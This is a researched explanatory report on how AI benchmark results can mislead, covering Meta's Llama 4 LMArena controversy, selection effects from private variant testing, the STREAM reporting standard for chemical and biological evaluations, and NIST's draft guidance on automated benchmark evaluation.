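In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta said Maverick had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta described that version in a footnote as optimised for conversation. Its score put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but it was not the version people could download.

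Meta's sentence was accurate, and the word "experimental" might have made specialists suspicious. But a company comparing performance with cost would naturally assume that it could get the high-scoring model. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reported that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, compared the experimental version's answers with the released model's and wrote that they weren't close.

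LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were longer than its rivals', more heavily formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena's style control setting adjusts ratings for the length and formatting of answers, and with it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were nearly equal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above two widely used Claude models, so 32nd place did not prove that the model was bad.

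In a statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules. LMArena was partly responsible too, because it listed a model that doesn't seem to have qualified under the site's existing rules. Those rules, published by the research group LMSYS (2024), limited the leaderboard to models that other people could use.

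### The test-set rumour and LeCun's remark

A more serious accusation spread at the same time. An anonymous author on a Chinese website, supposedly a Meta employee, wrote that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's training. The author claimed to have resigned over this and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the allegation was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He said people were seeing uneven quality because cloud services had not finished setting up the new models.

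Outside tests sometimes understate a new model. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, at first marked Llama 4's answers wrong when they took the form "The best answer is A". After it accepted that wording, the smaller Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. This supports part of Al-Dahle's explanation, but it doesn't apply to LMArena, where Meta had entered a different model.

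Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that Mark Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission that Meta manipulated its results.

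LeCun's remark is good evidence that senior people at Meta thought the choice of versions was improper. It is weaker evidence about the details, because LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start his own company after disagreements over Meta's direction, and he didn't name the benchmarks in the reported remarks. Choosing a different model for each test is a different offence from training on the test questions, so his remark doesn't support the anonymous rumour.

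### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its contests. On LMArena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

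If models A and B have equal ratings, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 17 points gives A a chance of about 52%, and a lead of 100 points gives it 64%. The leaderboard's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

The ratings can compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A's rating should be about 200 points above C's, so A should beat C about 76% of the time. This only works if preferences are consistent in this way and chains of contests connect all the models. The method also needs an unbiased sample of each model's results, and the sample is biased if a developer tests many versions and publishes only the one that scored highest by luck.

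The rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers. Voters may prefer a friendly, well-organised answer to a more accurate one, particularly if they can't check the facts. Meta's experimental version was well suited to this kind of test.

### What Cohere's researchers found

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of LMArena. They combined several datasets covering two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to LMArena in November 2024 that its models were appearing too rarely. The others came from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere therefore had a commercial interest in the findings, but as an entrant it was also well placed to notice how LMArena treated its models.

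To find hidden models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how anonymous models answered questions about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic labs. Private testing was common by then. LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

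Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers got. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Developers can learn from this data what voters ask and which answers they like. The researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A company could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better in general.

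LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not prove that the same training would work with human voters. The criticism is fair, though ArenaHard scores usually track the leaderboard closely. On access, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for, that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, and that large companies test more because they develop more models.

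The two sides disagreed less on some points than it seemed. LMArena said Singh and colleagues had reported open models' share of the data as 8.8%, when it was actually 40.9%. But the researchers gave 8.9% as the share for fully open-source models only, and counted open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

They also disagreed about whether private testing had been an "unstated policy". The 2024 rules from LMSYS allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately, but did not mention testing dozens of variants at once and choosing among them. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could do this.

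### How much a company gains by publishing its best score

LMArena first responded publicly that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison was disappointed because the response did not address the main objection, that a company could test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. The size of that advantage can be estimated.

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants, and each gets a rating that differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating will exceed the true one by an average of about 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.0σ for 27. Going from 10 variants to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation.

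The error in a model's rating depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its contests, the win rate after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and near 50% each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points. This estimate ignores ties and any error in the opponents' ratings.

| Votes per variant | Standard error of rating | Expected gain, best of 10 | Expected gain, best of 27 |
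|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |

LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The rough method used here gives 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible. Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting error alone could produce. LMArena was right that the researchers' choice of spread determined the result.

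The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right, since two ratings with errors of about 11 points will often differ by 17. But a company that picks the higher score is exploiting this noise, and here that would have ranked the model four places higher.

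The table could overstate the gains for several reasons. A company may choose its final model mainly for reasons other than its score, such as cost or coding ability. The variants' errors may also be correlated, because an error in a common opponent's rating pushes them all in the same direction. Votes cast after the release also dilute the lucky early ones. If a variant gained 16 points by luck from its first 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would reduce the gain to about 8. However, the company publishes its launch post before those votes come in, when the effect is largest.

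The estimate is too low if the variants really differ, as they usually would. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the voting error is 11, the best of 27 would score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points would be a lasting advantage with voters, and the other 11 would be luck. Cohere's researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. A developer can gain even more by studying the votes and training new variants to suit them.

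LMArena considers the lasting part of the gain a good thing because its tests help developers find their best models. This is a reasonable defence if voters' preferences match what customers need and the company releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do. Voting noise of 10 or 20 points could move a model several places, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from second place to 32nd, which came mainly from switching models.

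### Accurate scores and the wrong model

Others seem able to reproduce most of the scores that developers report. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, with results from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
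|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 points |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 points |

For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, dividing the difference between the two scores by the standard error. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed.

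This is useful evidence that companies don't routinely invent their numbers, but the test would miss a small exaggeration. With standard errors of two to three points, a reported score would have to be about four to six points too high before the test flagged it. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. That could easily be chance, or a slight tendency to report the better runs. Epoch cautions that its result may not apply to other benchmarks.

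Repeating a test also can't show whether a developer trained on the questions, because a model that has memorised the answers will do well in both the developer's run and Epoch's. The close match between the two results for Maverick therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rumour that Al-Dahle denied.

Maverick's LMArena score was as genuine as its GPQA score, because voters did prefer the experimental version's answers. As in the Astra launch, the comparison was misleading even though the numbers were right, because readers had to combine Maverick's low price with the rating of a model they couldn't get.

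A similar gap affected Meta's claim that Scout had an "industry-leading context window of 10M", meaning it could take in 10 million tokens of text at once. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalise to longer ones. In a Fiction.live test of questions about complicated stories, Scout got 15.6% right at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Developers can easily advertise how much text a model accepts, but customers want to know how much of it the model can use.

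### A leaderboard with paying customers

LMArena carried out several of its promised changes in 2025. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it began keeping a public list of retired models in June and promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. The policy also stated that developers could test multiple variants before a release. In September, LMArena (2025) began labeling the scores of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the released model collected enough new votes. This addresses the selection effect fairly directly, although LMArena did not specify how many votes were enough. It had first proposed 2,000, and only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel.

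*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), which Arena published after shortening its name, contains the rule closest to the Llama 4 dispute. A developer can now get a leaderboard score for a model up to two weeks before its full release if people can already try the model on Arena. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

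These rules were still in place in the autumn, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score. But companies may test many private variants, withdraw any of them, and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena did neither. Its rules also don't cover what a company writes in its own launch post, so a developer could quote a private variant's score there, with a footnote, much as Meta did.

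Arena has meanwhile changed its calculations many times, and it records the changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It began filtering out users with abnormal voting patterns in September 2025. In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in a new kind of contest that starts in the middle of a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. ARC Prize labels different test conditions and shows the result for each, whereas Arena mostly corrects for such differences inside a single rating, and only specialists can follow those corrections.

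The leaderboard's ownership changed more than its rules. It began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2024 it relied entirely on donated money, computing and model access. In May 2025, a month after the Llama 4 dispute, it raised $100 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It started selling evaluations to AI companies that September. When it announced another $150 million in January 2026, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. By June its annualized revenue was $100 million, and in October it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

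Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. There is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better position, and investors would lose a great deal if people stopped trusting the leaderboard. Still, Arena would now risk revenue if it publicly criticised a large customer as it criticised Meta in 2025. Complete voting records would let outsiders recalculate the rankings and check whether customers get special treatment. But since September 2025, Arena has promised to share only "a fraction" of the data, and its rules don't mention its earlier commitment to share every vote.

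## STREAM, a reporting standard written by evaluation researchers

ARC Prize and Arena can enforce their rules because developers want a place on their leaderboards. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities doesn't need a leaderboard, so it largely decides how much to tell readers about the test. In August 2025, a group of evaluation researchers published a reporting standard for these tests called STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Anyone can compare a system card with the standard to see what is missing, without a contract or access to the model.

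### From model cards to STREAM

System cards grew out of a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues. A model card sets out a model's basic details, its test results and other information about its risks. Many companies adopted the format but never agreed on what to put in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found little consistency in the details that companies gave about tests for dangerous abilities. Some companies cited a published benchmark that they had changed considerably, without clearly explaining the changes.

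Eight researchers wrote STREAM, including some at METR and SecureBio, which both reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, and at GovAI, which studies AI governance. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written in 2024. Three lead authors revised it separately, then the group merged the drafts and asked for comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

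Developers had some say in how demanding the standard is. The researchers adjusted it after hearing from leading companies and outside evaluators, and changed or removed criteria that people considered too sensitive. A developer may leave out a hazardous detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about it.

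The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and how people or models graded the responses |
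| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and attempts |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time spent on the results, and any disagreements |

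For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets the minimum requirement, a full point if it also gives the further details required, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that gives only a score of 47% gets no points for uncertainty. If it adds a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 52%, it gets half a point, and if it also states that the developer ran the test ten times, it gets the full point. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

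### Errors a reader can catch

Some of the criteria cover details that were unclear in earlier cases. One is that a report should state how many questions a test has, a number Reuel and Hardy could not find in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

Refusals are a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, gives its model 50 biology questions. The model gets 24 right and 14 wrong, and refuses to answer the other 12. Larkspur reports 48%, well below the human experts' 60%. But the model correctly answered 24 of the 38 questions it attempted, or 63%. If the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, an attacker who gets around the refusals has a model that beats the experts. Under STREAM, Larkspur has to state which safeguards were on and whether its testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, it also has to disclose how much refusals affected the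 result.

Average scores can also understate a model's danger. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over several runs but reaches 68.8% in the best one. Customers mostly care about the average, because they need the product to work reliably. But an attacker can repeat a question many times and may need only one good answer, so the maximum is more relevant to safety.

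The format of the questions can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct choice. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice before it was published, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

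Two of the criteria on interpretation are about the company more than the model. A report has to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which can expose a decision made in a few hours. It also has to describe notable disagreements. A researcher who thinks a "low risk" conclusion is wrong can rarely change it, but under this criterion the report would at least record the disagreement.

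### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by a vote. Only one did the initial grading for Gemini. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing.

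The comparison used 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. No single test came close to that combined standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

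| Report | Released | A useful detail | A gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Explained clearly how OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA | Did not discuss the effect of using the easier virology format |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Gave thresholds for individual tests | No sample from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Gave confidence intervals for the virology test | No human scores |

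The most important gap is in the Gemini report, where Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

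None of the reports satisfied the remaining seven criteria. All three lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may have worried that a sample question would help an attacker or leak into training data, but Reed and colleagues pointed out that a company can publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out. They accepted that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence case by case, and asked only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk.

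The grades are a starting point and not a measure of compliance, because the companies wrote all three reports before STREAM existed. The researchers also picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time. By contrast, Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking risks but didn't publish the results.

Reed and colleagues recommended grading later reports too, but no later STREAM grading seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and no developer appears to have announced that it follows the standard. The nearest equivalents use other methods. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed. It records, for instance, that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not test for chemical risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a format that lists who reported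 each of a model's scores and how much the scores from different sources differ.

### When the results don't support the conclusion

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), published about two months before STREAM, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made the more basic complaint that companies published test results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

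The clearest example is OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI rated below High despite its strong biology scores, without explaining what result would have changed that rating. METR later raised the same question in the gpt-oss review. Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Opus 4, which it said might have dangerous abilities, but it cleared the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions.

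A report could describe all of those tests fully and still leave this gap. McCaslin and colleagues, who thanked Stein-Perlman for feedback, acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if the tests or the risk assessment are badly flawed. The standard does require companies to connect their conclusions to the evidence and to name results that would have changed their minds, which is much of what Stein-Perlman wanted. But a grader checks only that the explanation is there, so someone else has to judge its quality.

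Stein-Perlman was also worried about elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which is likely but not certain.

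The post has other examples. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests didn't justify that conclusion. Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking these cases, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. They show that elicitation can greatly change a score, but not how often companies make serious elicitation mistakes.

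### Weak elicitation in sales claims and safety claims

A test run proves that a model can do at least as well as it did in that run, which is enough to support a sales claim. If a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems, the developer has shown that it can solve those problems, at least under those conditions. A safety claim is harder to prove because the developer has to show that nobody could get the model to do much better. A low score is evidence for this only if the testers tried about as hard as a capable attacker would.

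Weak elicitation therefore makes it easier to claim that a model is safe and harder to claim that it is capable. If a developer had treated any score above 0.4 on the RE-Bench tasks as dangerous, Sonnet 3.6 would have passed as safe with the 0.21 that Anthropic measured, but not with METR's 0.51. If the developer were instead advertising the model as a research assistant, it would have lost customers by reporting the lower score.

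OpenAI's researchers also had good reason to track down the settings behind GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3. A company has much less reason to look for bad settings after a low score on a bioweapons test, although OpenAI did look for them with gpt-oss.

One reader disagreed with Stein-Perlman, replying that current tests miss much of what makes a model useful in practice, such as the ability to remember a long project and learn from it. A model could beat experts on a quiz and still be little help to a would-be attacker, so a company might reasonably set its thresholds very high. This is a fair defence of the thresholds, but it makes the tests less informative, and it doesn't excuse a company from explaining its reasoning. Stein-Perlman was not sure that any of this mattered much, and doubted that test results often changed what companies did.

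The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI later decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had with ChatGPT Agent. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* reports that a later model specialised in biology also reached High but not Critical, the next level up. OpenAI no longer has to defend rating models like these below High, but rating them below Critical raises the same question about what result would have changed the rating.

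### More about abilities than about risks

Chemical and biological tests are only a small part of what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower policies. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond.

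| Indicator | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests abilities before release and publishes results with the release | 12 |
| Tests risks before release and publishes results with the release | 4 |
| Publishes code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Publishes code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Discloses how far training data overlaps with ability tests | 0 |

The four companies that published risk results on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Some companies may have lost the point because they published late. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was late.

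On average, companies satisfied 40% of the indicators on abilities and 32% of those on risks. The difference looks modest because companies were willing to discuss risks in general, though much less willing to publish results. Nine of the 13 listed the risks they had considered, while only seven listed the abilities they had trained for. Wan and colleagues suggest that good scores on abilities help to sell a model, while disclosing risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

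The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but some of the fall comes from changes to the indicators. The researchers had rewritten most of them and made several stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions these changes but still presents the result as a decline. Cases where companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed are better evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

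The index is also over a year old and covers models released by about May 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a broader set of tests. The institute grades companies by a different method, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier counts.

### A checklist nobody has to follow

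A checklist is one of the easiest ways for researchers to influence a capability claim. Reed and colleagues needed only three public documents, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission to see the gpt-oss tests and again to publish its review. Complying is also easy, since a company can satisfy many of the criteria in a few sentences, and McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template. A company's own researchers could also use the list to argue for including an awkward detail, because pointing to a published standard is easier than insisting on a personal preference.

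STREAM's weakness is enforcement. McCaslin and colleagues drew some inspiration from a reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019 and other conferences then widely adopted. A conference can require authors to complete a checklist before it accepts their paper, but nobody has that power over a system card. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that some risk reporting now falls under laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies can still choose whether to follow STREAM.

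Graders also have to trust most of what a company reports. They can see that a company describes its elicitation, but not whether the description is complete. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a company has changed a benchmark, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell when a company has ignored one of these criteria.

STREAM also leaves out much of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined model cards in which benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The rest included experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. STREAM offers only preliminary advice for these experiments, though they can come closer to the real danger than a quiz does.

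Benchmarks are becoming less useful as evidence that a model is safe. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. SecureBio disclosed when it had access and that OpenAI had switched off biological content filtering, which helps readers interpret the scores. But scores this high can't rule out a dangerous ability, however well they are documented, and they don't prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic had been largely justified in adding safeguards under similar uncertainty, and that harder tests might be needed to reduce that uncertainty.

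Once a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous, readers mainly need to know whether the safeguards work. Under STREAM, a developer must report which safeguards were on during a test, but not how well they resist attackers. Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any tests of how well their safeguards worked.

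## Standards bodies and the rules for AI evaluation

Developers don't have to follow a checklist like STREAM until someone with power over them adopts it. Governments and formal standards bodies have more influence over developers, because regulators refer to their documents and buyers can write them into contracts. Researchers can influence these documents by commenting on drafts or joining the committees that write them. Company employees can do the same as part of their paid work.

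### What NIST asks evaluators to do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that specialises in measurement, has written guidance on the kind of benchmark tests that developers report in launch posts. Its AI centre published a first draft, "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models" (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026. NIST has since renamed the centre, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". An executive order had told agencies to use that term in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

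The guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that it is mainly for technical staff at developers, customers and outside testers, so the marketers who write much of a launch post are not its intended readers. The table summarises the draft from two accounts of it, Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The last column applies the draft to an invented company, Larkspur.

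| Stage | What NIST asks evaluators to do | What Larkspur would do |
|---|---|---|
| Define | State what they are measuring and why, and whether the benchmark measures it directly or stands in for it | Admit that finding named clauses is only part of reviewing a contract |
| Run | Choose settings that allow fair comparison and resemble real use, control costs, and prevent cheating | Test its rival in the same harness, and test the version customers get |
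| Analyse | Give a confidence interval or standard error | Report 78%, with a range of about 72% to 84% |
| Report | Share details and data, and limit claims to what the test supports | Publish results for each lease and drop "like an experienced lawyer" |

Fair comparison and realism can conflict, as they did in ARC Prize's two official results for GPT-6 Astra. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, addressed this problem in July 2026 in *Best Practice*, which builds on NIST's draft. *Best Practice* advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. By that standard, both of ARC Prize's harnesses are legitimate, but OpenAI's launch table is not, because only Astra had the more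 helpful settings.

### "Report Qualified Claims"

NIST's Practice 3.3, "Report Qualified Claims", would change the wording of a launch post more than any other practice. According to Smith, NIST advises evaluators not to generalise a result beyond the benchmark's intended scope. Larkspur could comply by writing, "Given ten attempts per lease, Larkspur 3 found 78% of named clauses in 200 commercial leases (95% confidence interval: 72% to 84%). We did not test whether it notices missing clauses." A law firm would learn much more from this than from the original sentence, but it might be less likely to buy the model.

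NIST recommends other practices less strongly. It suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so a developer that considers this and decides against it can still be following the guidance. NIST also describes releasing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 out of 100 questions correctly. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the higher-scoring model may be no better.

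Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more sensitive than checking for overlap. But even that comparison would not show that the rival is better here. Suppose the rival got every question right that the first model did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same model one time in eight.

In AI 800-3, a companion report published in February 2026, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can allow for some questions being harder than others. In many cases these methods measured the uncertainty in the results more precisely than current techniques.

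### Comments on the draft

NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 but did not plan to publish them, so the only comments that are easy to find are the ones commenters posted themselves. AI companies may well have commented too, but outsiders can't readily check what they asked for.

Princeton researchers argued that accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

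Repeated runs can reveal differences in reliability between agents with the same score. Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. They look the same in a single run. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, but the second solves only about 17 tasks in all five runs, because 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. A customer can avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

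Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), were more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they warned that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody makes detecting it an objective. They wanted legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and human checks alongside automated scores. NFHA had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas depending on their race, and its own checks caught invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring missed.

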